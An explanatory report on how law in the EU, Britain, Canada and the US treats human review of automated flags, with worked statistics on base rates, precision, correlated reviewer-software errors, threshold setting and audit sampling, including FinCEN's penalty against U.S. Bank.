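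Suppose a welfare office's software flags a claimant as a fraud risk, a caseworker clicks "approve", and the office stops the payments. The caseworker counts as having made the decision only if they had real influence on the result. The Article 29 Working Party, the forerunner of the EDPB, warned in its 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement".

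Under *SCHUFA*, the claimant can also argue that the flag itself is the decision if the caseworker draws strongly on it. But the judgment concerned two separate companies, and it is uncertain how far it applies within one office. If the same office runs the software and makes the decision, it can be asked to explain both, so the gap that worried the Wiesbaden court largely disappears. The risk of circumvention remains, because if the judgment did not apply, the office could avoid the prohibition by having a caseworker nominally approve the flag.

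The court did not define "draws strongly", and the share of flags that reviewers confirm is an imperfect guide to it. A careful caseworker would confirm 98% of flags if 98% of them were right. But if only a quarter were right, a caseworker who confirmed 98% would be approving nearly all the wrong ones too. A regulator therefore also needs to know how often the flags are right and what the caseworker looked at.

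The EDPS proposes a simpler starting point in its 2025 paper on human oversight. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the process is automated and apply effective oversight accordingly. The EDPS states that the paper offers no legal interpretation, so this is good-practice advice and does not extend the ruling.

### Duties that depend on a complaint

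The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, lets software remove a post or suspend an account without a person checking first, because platforms remove far more posts than people could check individually. The platform must tell the user why it acted and whether it used automation. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge through the platform's own system.

The human check comes at the complaint stage, where Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. This wording is looser than the rule for air passengers, because supervising a decision may involve less than reviewing the case individually. The duty has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, with an exemption for small companies. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves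 it up.

In a complaint system, reviewers spend their time on cases that somebody disputes, and users can add facts that the software did not have, such as that a violent phrase was a joke. But users who do not understand the notice, or who give up, get no review. The overturn rate among complaints is also a poor guide to how often removals in general are wrong, because people with a good case are probably more likely to complain.

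Review on request under the GDPR has the same weakness. It also helps little when the harm is immediate. A traveller who misses a flight because of a wrong flag may win the complaint a month later, too late for the trip.

### Britain, Canada and the United States

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which Britain had inherited from the EU, with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. These took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter conditions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

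The Act puts into law a test that EU regulators had set out only in guidance. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. A minister may also make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

Unlike the test in *SCHUFA*, the UK test does not depend on whether an earlier score was already the decision. British courts may take the EU judgment into account but do not have to follow it. A London lender whose staff seriously consider other evidence might therefore satisfy the UK rule even if a credit score usually determines the outcome. If its staff merely copy the score into a letter, the lender would fail under either approach.

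Canada's federal government requires more human involvement when more is at stake. Under the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department answers a questionnaire to determine its system's impact level, from I to IV. At levels I and II, software may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse, a person must make the final decision.

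The directive covers technology that assists an official as well as technology that replaces one, so a department cannot avoid the rules simply by having someone approve the software's output. The EU's Court of Justice had to solve the same problem in *SCHUFA*. But the directive is an internal government policy, and it does not apply to private companies, provincial governments or national security systems.

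The United States has no general law requiring a person to check automated flags or decisions, but the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 contains a rule much like the European ones. A federal benefit agency that finds a discrepancy by comparing databases may not cut someone's payments based on the match alone. It must investigate and confirm the information independently, notify the person and allow time to respond, often 30 days. An internal board can waive the independent check for certain basic data if it is highly confident that the data are accurate.

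In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to provide suitable human oversight of "high-impact" AI and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal to a person (memorandum M-25-21). Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers. An administration can rewrite such a memorandum without Congress.

California's privacy regulator has gone further for private companies. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses software in place of human judgement for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing or jobs, must generally let consumers opt out. In some cases it can instead offer an appeal to a person with power to overturn the result. These duties don't apply if a person is genuinely involved in the decision. Under the regulations, that person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information,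 and have authority to change the decision.

### Tests for a real review

These definitions overlap a good deal. Under the Article 29 Working Party's 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The ICO expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation, not just apply it routinely. The EDPS, drawing on Sterz and colleagues (2024), adds that reviewers need a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real freedom to disagree, and intentions that fit the role.

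A reviewer needs the authority to overrule a flag and must be able to use it without getting into trouble. According to the EDPS, advisers in Poland's employment service could formally override a program that sorted jobseekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. Reviewers may also hesitate because they fear blame if they clear someone who later turns out to be dangerous. By this test, ETIAS officials do not conduct a real review when an entry ban obliges them to refuse a permit, although the central unit has already checked whether the ban concerns the right person.

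A competent reviewer needs to understand both the software and the subject, such as radiology for medical scans or finance for credit scores. The EDPS also recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures and explaining what to do about them. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, organisations using high-risk systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

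The caseworker must have more information than the score. A caseworker who sees only "fraud risk: 87" has nothing to compare it with. An explanation such as "undeclared income" is more useful, but the caseworker still needs payslips or an answer from the claimant to find out whether the income exists. Without that evidence, the review tests only whether the software's conclusion follows from its own data. The US matching law requires an agency to confirm the facts independently before it cuts a benefit.

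How long a review needs to take depends on the question. The EDPS contrasts checking that a photograph shows someone driving, which can be quick, with judging whether the driver is committing an offence. None of these laws sets a minimum review time. A reviewer with 240 flags in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, before any breaks. That might be enough to compare a person's birth date with one on a sanctions list, but not to obtain a copy of a will.

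Finally, a record of reasons lets an outsider check the other conditions. A log of someone clicking "confirm" proves only that the person was there. ETIAS requires a named official and a justification, and a useful justification would mention evidence that the software did not supply. If hundreds of files contain the same sentence, an auditor has good reason to doubt that anyone considered each one.

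The EDPS includes intentions in its list of conditions because an organisation can meet all the others and still have reviewers who do not want to find mistakes. Staff whose bonuses depend on the number of cases they close, or who put the company's interests ahead of fairness, may have the time and power to reject a flag but no reason to do so. Intentions are probably the hardest condition on the list to write into law.

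The tests also concern how reviewers work, not how often they are right. A reviewer could have authority, training, evidence and ten minutes per case and still miss most wrong flags. Such a review might fully satisfy Article 22, because the prohibition concerns whether a person took part in the decision. It is much less likely to satisfy the CJEU's reasoning on air passengers, because the court relied on the human check to make up for the software's errors.

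### Reasons for involving a person

Accuracy is the most obvious reason to have a person review flags. The anti-money-laundering regulation gives it as a purpose of human intervention, and the passenger data judgments are based on it. This reason holds only if reviewers find wrong flags without rejecting so many correct ones that the results get worse.

Lawmakers have also had other reasons for requiring human review. When the European Commission proposed the GDPR's predecessor in 1990, it wanted people to be able to take part in decisions important to them, and it objected to institutions deciding solely on the basis of a person's "data shadow". This is an argument from dignity. A claimant may reasonably want a person to consider her circumstances, even if a program would reach the same answer, because otherwise the office treats her only as a member of a statistical group. SCHUFA's scoring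 does this by assigning people to groups with similar characteristics and predicting that they will behave as those groups did.

The chance to contest a decision is a third reason. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions the right to express a point of view, obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. The CJEU clarified the right to an explanation in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, as A&O Shearman reports. A mobile phone company had refused a customer because of her credit score, and the court reaffirmed *SCHUFA*, according to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help.

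Lawmakers also want someone to be responsible. In 1992 the Commission warned that a computer's answer can look so objective that officials give it too much weight and abdicate their own responsibilities. A named official can be questioned by a court, disciplined or asked to apologise. But the EDPS points out that an organisation may blame the reviewer for a failure that its own software, deadlines or training caused. Holding the reviewer responsible is fair only if they had a real chance to prevent the mistake, and the managers who chose the system should share the responsibility.

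These last three reasons hold even if reviewers catch few errors, as long as they pay attention. If a caseworker approves flags without reading them, the claimant gets no more consideration than she would from automated screening alone. But a caseworker who listens to her, explains the decision and takes responsibility for it has done something useful even if the result doesn't change.

The reasons for human review also lead to different designs. People can contest decisions through a good complaints procedure, and a department can make a senior official answerable for the whole system. Neither requires somebody to open every file. Dignity may require individual attention before a serious decision, such as stopping a family's benefits, but hardly before a program clears a payment after a brief delay. The case for checking every flag in advance, including minor ones, therefore depends mostly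 on accuracy. If reviewers were less accurate than the software, a legislature would have to decide how many extra mistakes to accept in exchange for the other benefits of review, and the people who suffered those mistakes might not agree.

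## Why are most flags for rare events wrong?

Most flags for rare events are wrong because innocent people far outnumber real cases. Even a tiny error rate among the innocent can produce more wrong flags than there are real cases. A reviewer can remove many of the wrong flags, but fewer if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the software.

### The precision formula

Suppose a border agency screens one million travellers, of whom 100 are smuggling drugs, so the base rate is 0.01%. The agency's software has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the smugglers and misses 10. Its false positive rate is 0.5%, so it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 innocent travellers. Of about 5,090 flags, 90 are right, so the precision is about 1.8%.

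Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the rates alone. Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, derives the rule by calculating in two ways the chance that two things are both true. In this example, the share of travellers who are flagged smugglers is the base rate times the sensitivity (0.01% × 90% = 0.009%). It is also the share of travellers who are flagged times the precision, so the precision is 0.009% divided by the share of travellers who are flagged.

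Two groups of travellers have a flag. Smugglers with a flag make up 0.009% of all travellers, and innocent people with a flag make up 0.5% of the remaining 99.99%. The full formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In the example, this is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.0049995), or about 0.018.

The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. Before the software runs, the odds that a given traveller is a smuggler are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies these odds by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 0.9 / 0.005, or 180. The odds become about 1 to 56, which means about 56 wrong flags for each correct one.

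A flag that multiplies the odds of guilt by 180 is strong evidence, but the starting odds here were so low that a flagged traveller is still very probably innocent. Concluding from the factor of 180 alone that a flagged person is probably guilty ignores those starting odds. Lawyers and statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, and Pollanen (2025) warns against it in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*.

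### What raises precision

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an American report that covers lie-detector tests in security screening, lists three factors that determine how many errors a test makes: its accuracy, its threshold and the base rate. Changing one number at a time in the example shows that these factors do not affect precision equally when real cases are rare.

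| | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% |
| Base rate ten times higher (1,000 smugglers) | 900 | 4,995 | 15.3% |
| False positive rate ten times lower (0.05%) | 90 | 500 | 15.3% |
| Both of these tenfold changes | 900 | 500 | 64.3% |

Perfect sensitivity barely improves precision, because the software was already finding most of the smugglers and the 5,000 false flags remain. A base rate ten times higher and a false positive rate ten times lower have almost the same effect on precision, since each multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by about ten. However, the software still flags about 5,000 innocent travellers when smuggling is more common, compared with only 500 when the false positive rate is lower.

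An agency looking for drug smugglers can raise the base rate by screening a narrower group. If all 100 smugglers used routes that carry only 100,000 of the travellers, screening only those routes would produce 90 true flags and 500 false ones. But smugglers may then move to routes the agency doesn't screen. Raising the threshold for a flag also lowers the false positive rate, but the screening then misses more smugglers.

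The false positive rate in the example would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 for half the flags to be right, and to about 1 in 100,000 for 90% to be right. Few systems that look for suspicious behaviour come close. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson applied the base-rate argument to software that detects computer break-ins by looking for unusual activity. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning systems for this purpose still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000. A rate of 1 in 100 would give the border agency 10,000 false flags.

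Requiring several suspicious signs at once prevents fewer false flags than one might expect. Pollanen imagines a system that checks 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person would match five on average by chance, and about 226 in a million would match 15 or more. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is far smaller, about 3 in 10^35, but the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000. The figure of 226 assumes that the indicators are unrelated. If they tend to occur together, as visits to neighbouring places do, even more innocent people will reach the threshold.

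Rare cases do not always mean poor precision, though. Pollanen contrasts this kind of screening with DNA profiles, for which the chance of a coincidental match can be around one in a trillion. At that rate, a search of a million profiles will almost never produce a false match by coincidence. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, gives an example in which a system flags 99 terrorists and 9,999 other people. If the false positive rate in that example fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the system would flag about 10 innocent people, and roughly nine flags in ten would be right. The explainer's conclusion that the problem cannot be avoided "even with improved accuracy" is therefore too strong. It is unclear, however, whether anyone can build such a system from booking data, which is much less distinctive than DNA.

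### What "99.5% accuracy" means for a flagged person

The company that sold the border agency its software could truthfully advertise it as 99.5% accurate, because it classifies 99.5% of all travellers correctly. It also clears 99.5% of innocent travellers. A police officer who heard this figure might think that a flagged traveller has only a 0.5% chance of being innocent, when the real chance is about 98.2%.

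The officer cannot tell from the advertised accuracy how far to trust a flag, because that also depends on whom the agency screens. If the agency used the same software only on people whom informants had named, and one in five of them were smugglers, about 98% of the flags would be right, assuming the error rates stayed the same. The software's precision can therefore be 2% or 98% with the same advertised accuracy.

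A flag with a precision of 1.8% is still informative, because it raises the chance that a traveller is a smuggler from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 57. That may justify reading the booking more closely, but it is far too low for an arrest. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* makes a similar point about fire alarms, which are worth having even though most are false, because a false alarm does little harm and a real one can save lives.

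### The reviewer as a second test

Suppose that a reviewer checks all 5,090 flags, rejects 80% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the true ones. About 1,000 false flags and 85 or 86 true ones remain, so precision rises from 1.8% to about 8%. The review clears 4,000 innocent people, but it also clears four or five smugglers, in addition to the 10 that the software missed. The sensitivity of the whole process therefore falls from 90% to 85.5%.

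The earlier bank example involves the same trade-off, and *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes it for doctors who diagnose a disease only if two tests are positive. In the border example, the agency clears almost 900 innocent travellers for each smuggler it loses. Most people would probably accept that if the software were looking for drugs, but they might hesitate if it were looking for bombs.

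Even after this fairly good review, about 12 innocent people remain flagged for every smuggler. For half of the confirmed flags to be right, the reviewer would have to reject more than 98% of the false flags while keeping 95% of the true ones.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of reviewers, just as it is of software. This reviewer decides about 80% of flags correctly, but a colleague who rejected every flag unread would be right about 98% of the time. To judge its reviewers, an agency needs separate accuracy figures for true and false flags. The rates used here are assumed, although experiments have measured how reviewers actually perform.

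### When the reviewer and the software make the same mistakes

In the calculation above, the software flags 0.5% of innocent travellers and the reviewer confirms 20% of those flags, so 0.1% of innocent travellers, or about 1,000 people, end up with a confirmed flag. This is correct if 20% is the reviewer's confirmation rate for innocent people whom the software has flagged. It may be badly wrong if the agency measured that rate on ordinary innocent travellers, because the software picks out the ones who look most like smugglers.

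Multiplying rates from separate tests requires the errors to be independent. Here, that means the reviewer is no more likely to misjudge an innocent person whom the software flagged than any other innocent person. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* assumes independence in its formulas for combining two medical tests. It notes that the assumption is common because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers rarely report how their tests depend on each other.

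When cases are rare, independent evidence can greatly raise the chance that a flag is correct. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has flagged a patient and nothing else is known, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If both have flagged the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI system mainly summarises the same X-ray the doctor has already read, its agreement adds almost no information.

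If the border agency ran its software twice on the same data, it would get the same 5,090 flags both times, and precision would still be 1.8%. Multiplying the rates as if the runs were independent would wrongly predict that 81 true flags and 25 false ones survive both runs, a precision of 76%. A person who rereads that data may also draw many of the same conclusions as the program. Balayla warns that repeating a medical test may not count as a new observation if the conditions are the same or the same person interprets the result, and recommends a different test where one is available.

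Fanshawe and colleagues report data from 1,309 patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 of these people would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. Requiring two positive results would raise precision from 6.5% to 11%, compared with about 42% if the false positives had been independent. It would also miss one of the nine cancers that the first test found.

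People and software can make the same errors even when they work separately, because some cases are difficult for everybody. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed on the same tests substantially more often than chance would predict. Similarly, a traveller who pays cash for a last-minute ticket and brings far too much luggage may worry a reviewer for the same reasons the software flagged them.

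Reviewers and software can get the same cases wrong, and seeing the software's verdict can make this more likely. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put questions about matters such as unsafe or deceptive AI behaviour to a language model and to groups of three people. Groups working alone got 62.5% of the questions right, but only 36.7% of those the model got wrong. Groups who saw an AI assistant's suggested answers got 20.6% of those same questions right. The comparison was observational, so the suggestions may not account for the whole difference.

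Suppose the border agency's reviewer sees only the flag and the booking data that the software used, and rejects 30% of the false flags instead of 80%.

| | Smugglers | Innocent travellers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Confirmed by a reviewer who rejects 80% of false flags | 85 or 86 | 1,000 | 7.9% |
| Confirmed by a reviewer who rejects 30% of false flags | 85 or 86 | 3,500 | 2.4% |

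Precision hardly changes, even though the agency still pays someone to read 5,090 files and the reviewer still wrongly clears four or five smugglers. The last row may be slightly unfair to the reviewer, since a person who tends to agree with the software will probably also keep more of the true flags. But even if the reviewer kept all 90, precision would be only 2.5%.

When two tests tend to make the same errors, statisticians add a term called the covariance to the product of their error rates, as *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* does for tests of a disease in sheep. Suppose the software flags 0.5% of innocent travellers, and the reviewer would wrongly confirm 20% of innocent travellers overall but confirms 70% of those the software flags. If the errors were independent, the software and the reviewer would both be wrong about 0.1% of innocent travellers.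 The true share is 0.35%, so the covariance is 0.25 percentage points.

The correlation between the two sets of errors is then only about 0.09, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Yet three and a half times as many innocent people have their flags confirmed as would if the errors were independent. An auditor who saw only the correlation might think the errors were nearly independent. The correlation is small because the software flags so few innocent people, and it could not exceed 0.14 here even if the reviewer confirmed every false flag. Comparing the number of shared errors with the number that independence predicts, as Amoei and colleagues propose for hospitals, shows the problem much more clearly.

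Stricter software also helps less when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as the software. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers pairs of similar faces that face recognition programs had confused, without telling them the programs' verdicts. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs that could pass only a loose threshold and 21% of those that could pass a much stricter one, about two and a half times the rate. If the reviewer's error rate at the border rose by a similar factor when the false positive rate fell tenfold, the reviewer might confirm 50% of the remaining 500 false flags instead of 20%. That would leave 250 innocent people with confirmed flags instead of 100, still far fewer than the original 1,000.

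People who receive a confirmed flag can easily overestimate how likely it is to be right. Amin and colleagues call it "correlation neglect" when people treat two opinions as independent even though they rest partly on the same evidence. A customs officer who treats the software and the reviewer as independent, and multiplies their rates, will expect about one confirmed flag in 13 to be right. With the reviewer who rejects only 30% of the false flags, the actual figure is one in 42.

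## How is the line for "high risk" drawn, and how is its error measured?

An organisation can set its threshold by weighing the consequences of errors, by counting how many flags its staff can check, by fixing an error rate in advance, or by writing rules from experience. It then estimates the error by checking samples of cases as thoroughly as it can. The law often requires organisations to measure the error but rarely sets a limit on it.

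### Weighing the costs

Suppose software gives a payment a probability p of being fraudulent. Call the cost of flagging an innocent payment C_fp and the cost of missing a fraudulent one C_fn. Flagging the payment has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, because the flag does harm only if the payment is innocent. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

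p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a wrong flag costs a bank $10 in staff time and annoyance, and a missed fraud costs $490, the bank should flag any payment with more than a 2% chance of being fraudulent. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. William Blackstone, an 18th-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, which puts the threshold for conviction at 10/11, or about 91%.

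The method suits card issuers, who can estimate the cost of both errors in money. A border agency has to decide how many wrongly flagged travellers are as bad as one missed smuggler, which is a political judgement. If it decides on 100, its threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The table adds two stricter settings to the earlier example of a million travellers and 100 smugglers.

| Threshold | Smugglers flagged | Innocent travellers flagged | Precision |
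|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Medium | 75 | 1,500 | 4.8% |
| High | 50 | 200 | 20% |

The agency should choose the medium threshold. Moving from the medium to the low threshold flags 15 more smugglers and 3,500 more innocent people, so only 0.4% of the extra flags are right, which fails the 1% test. Across all the low threshold's flags, 1.8% are right, but the formula applies to each case, or at least to each group of cases with similar scores. An average over all flags can hide a large group that isn't worth flagging.

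The cost of a false flag also depends on how often reviewers reject it. Suppose it costs $20 to read a file, a wrongly confirmed flag does $1,000 of harm, a missed case costs $10,000, and reviewers never clear a real case. If reviewers reject 80% of false flags, a false flag costs $220 on average and the threshold should be about 2.2%. If they reject only 30%, it costs $720 and the threshold should be about 6.7%. An agency that overestimates how many false flags its reviewers reject will therefore set its threshold too low and harm more innocent people.

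All of this requires the software to produce real probabilities. Among payments that it gives a 2% chance of fraud, about 2% should turn out to be fraudulent. If the software instead gives scores on the developer's own scale, such as 87, the bank can't tell which score corresponds to a 2% chance of fraud until someone has checked how often payments with each score are fraudulent.

### Starting from the number of reviewers

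An organisation can instead flag only as many of the highest-scoring cases as its staff can check. If the border agency can read only 250 files for every million travellers, it has to use the high threshold and miss half the smugglers. The threshold then moves with the workload, so a traveller flagged on a quiet day might pass with the same score on a busy one.

For years, U.S. Bank limited its flags to the number its staff could review. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act, described the practice in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). The bank ran 22 rules over its customers' transactions and capped the number of flags from the six rules that produced the most. The software also would not flag an account again within 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked. In 2012 the bank had over $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators. An employee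 noted that the number of flags they reviewed was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

The bank later re-examined part of this period and filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity that it had missed because of the limits. FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty for this and other violations.

Any organisation with limited staff has to leave some cases unchecked, and ranking them by score is better than picking at random. But the bank's regulator had warned it several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. The regulator thought a bank should work out which transactions are risky enough to investigate, then hire enough people to do it.

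### Fixing the false match rate

Face recognition programs give each pair of photographs a similarity score, but each developer uses its own scale. Agencies therefore usually choose a false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that the software labels as matches, and set the threshold at the score that produces that rate.

Edakoth and colleagues did this for four commercial programs. They compared passport-style photographs of 2,091 people and found, for each program, the scores that gave false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The 1-in-1,000 threshold, for example, is set so that a thousandth of the pairs showing different people score above it.

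The strictest setting rests on very little data. With one photograph each, 2,091 people make about 2.2 million pairs, so only about two pairs would score above a threshold of one in a million. Adding or removing a few people who look alike could shift that threshold noticeably. Blurred or badly lit photographs can produce a different error rate from passport photographs at the same threshold.

The right false match rate depends on how many comparisons the software makes. At a passport gate it makes one, between the traveller's face and the photograph in the passport. When police search a watchlist of 10,000 faces, it makes 10,000 comparisons for each person who walks past. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, an innocent passer-by would match about ten people on the list. At 1 in 1,000,000, about one in 100 innocent passers-by would match somebody, so a million of them would still produce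 about 10,000 false matches. Searches of a list therefore need stricter thresholds than one-to-one checks, but the faces that reviewers must tell apart are then more alike.

A fixed false positive rate makes programs comparable and is easy to write into a contract. But it doesn't reflect how common real cases are or how serious a mistake is. In the border example, an agency that fixed the rate at 0.5% would end up with the low threshold, which failed the cost test.

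### Writing rules

In passenger screening, officials decide in advance which combinations of facts produce a hit. For example, a hypothetical rule might flag anyone who pays cash for a one-way ticket on a certain route less than 48 hours before departure. The 48 hours is a threshold even though there is no overall score, and changing it to 24 would reduce the number of hits.

A reviewer can see exactly why a passenger met such a rule, but nobody knows a rule's error rate until somebody measures it. Officials also tend to base rules on cases they have already caught, so the rules may never reflect smugglers who behave differently. EU law requires passenger information units to review their criteria regularly, and during a review a unit can count how many of each rule's hits its reviewers reject.

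Organisations often combine these methods. U.S. Bank wrote rules first and then limited the number of flags according to its staff.

### Estimating the error

Before using a screening system, an organisation can run it on labelled test data, meaning past cases whose correct answers are already known, and count the errors. Testers can also invent cases, such as a chain of payments that imitates a known laundering method, to see whether the system flags them.

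The next step may be shadow running, in which the software screens live cases but nobody acts on its flags. The organisation learns how many flags to expect and how they differ from the existing system's. It does not learn which flags are right unless somebody investigates them, so a shadow run is mostly useful for detecting unexpected flag volumes and data quality problems.

Once the system is in use, an auditor can draw flags at random and have them checked again. The second reviewer should have more time and evidence than the first and should not know what the first one decided. The auditor must also draw from all flags, including those that reviewers rejected. Suppose the auditor samples 400 flags and finds that 320 are wrong. The estimated share of wrong flags is 80%, and the usual 95% margin is

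1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) ≈ 0.039

The interval therefore runs from about 76% to 84%. If the auditor repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many flags, or 1,600. Precision depends much more on the sample size than on the total number of flags, so a sample of 400 would be about as informative for a system that had raised 50,000 flags as for one that had raised five million.

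This formula works badly when nearly all the flags are wrong, as is common when screening for rare events. If only 2 of 100 checked flags are right, it gives a range for precision of −0.7% to 4.7%, although precision can't be negative. The Wilson method, which statisticians prefer for small counts, gives about 0.6% to 7%. That range is too wide to tell whether 1 flag in 150 or 1 in 15 is right, so an agency that needs to know has to check many more than 100 flags.

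It also matters who does the checking. At U.S. Bank, the employee who managed the monitoring software prepared the reports that were supposed to validate it, even after the regulator had objected that an earlier validation was not independent.

### Counting the misses

To estimate the misses, an auditor has to sample the unflagged cases that reviewers never see, and the numbers are discouraging.

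Suppose an auditor investigates 300 randomly chosen people whom the software did not flag and finds no real cases. If 1% of unflagged people were real cases, the chance of finding none among 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. This is called the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. But at that limit, a million unflagged people could still include about 10,000 real cases. To lower the limit to 100 in a million, the auditor would have to investigate about 30,000 people and find no real cases.

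In the border example with the low threshold, the software misses 10 smugglers among about 995,000 unflagged travellers. A random sample of 300 of these travellers would have a 0.3% chance of including any of the smugglers. Each check would also mean investigating someone the agency has no reason to suspect. That is harder to justify at a border than at a bank, where an analyst can examine payments without troubling the customer.

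Reviewers can find missed cases with less work by looking where they are most likely. From 2007 to 2012, U.S. Bank had investigators review samples of transactions just below its alert thresholds, a method called below-threshold testing. In November 2011 its staff concluded that, over the previous year, about half of the transactions reviewed had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests were exposing how much suspicious activity the thresholds missed.

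A result like that is strong evidence that a threshold is too high, but it doesn't give the total number of misses. Suppose another bank has a million unflagged payments, of which 10,000 are just below the threshold. Its auditor checks 500 of these and finds 25 real cases, which suggests about 500 misses in that group. The auditor then checks 500 of the other 990,000 and finds none. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of that larger group, or about 5,900 payments, could still be real cases, far more than the 500 estimated just below the threshold.

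Other sources, such as police investigations and victims' complaints, also reveal misses. These sources show what kinds of misses occur, but successful criminals are the least likely to appear in them.

### What makes an estimate mislead

The most common label in screening data is a reviewer's decision. U.S. Bank's figure of one half, for example, is based on reports of suspicion, not proven crimes. If reviewers confirm every flag, the software's precision, measured against their decisions, will be 100%. Developers may then train the next version on the same labels, and it will learn to repeat the reviewers' mistakes. It will learn nothing from real cases that nobody flagged, unless they were discovered another way.

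A label can also be too narrow. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted one false claim in the source material for each of a set of questions and had AI models write answers from it. Other models, and sometimes the same ones, then checked the answers against the original sources for any factual error. The label recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted claim, so a judge that flagged a different mistake appeared to have raised a false alarm. When people examined 25 of these apparent false positives, they found other real errors, mistakes in the labels and unclear cases, but no genuine false alarms. The experiment tested AI judges of text, but the same thing could happen in a welfare office. If the office's data record only undeclared income, a correct flag on a claimant who failed to report a change of address could be counted as a false alarm.

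Some outsiders use appeals as a substitute for labels. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses how many users appealed against Meta's decisions, and how often they succeeded, to judge whether a sharp rise in enforcement had caught more posts that broke no rules. A rise in successful appeals is a useful warning, but appeals can't show what share of all removals are wrong.

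An estimate can also go out of date, which engineers call drift. Smugglers change routes, customers adopt new ways of paying, and an airline changes the format of its bookings. If smuggling became half as common, the precision of the border agency's software would fall by almost half, even if the software stayed the same. Detecting drift takes repeated, reasonably large samples. If 80% of 400 sampled flags were wrong last year and 84% of 400 are wrong this year, the four-point difference may be chance, because its margin of error is more than five points.

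An average error rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose 20,000 of the agency's innocent travellers belong to a minority whose names the software handles badly, and it flags 5% of them, or 1,000 people. The other 4,000 false flags fall on about 980,000 people, a rate of 0.4%. The overall rate is still 0.5%, although 2% of the travellers receive a fifth of the false flags. A sample of flags would not reveal this, because almost all the flags are wrong in both groups, so the auditor also needs to know how many people in each group the agency screened.

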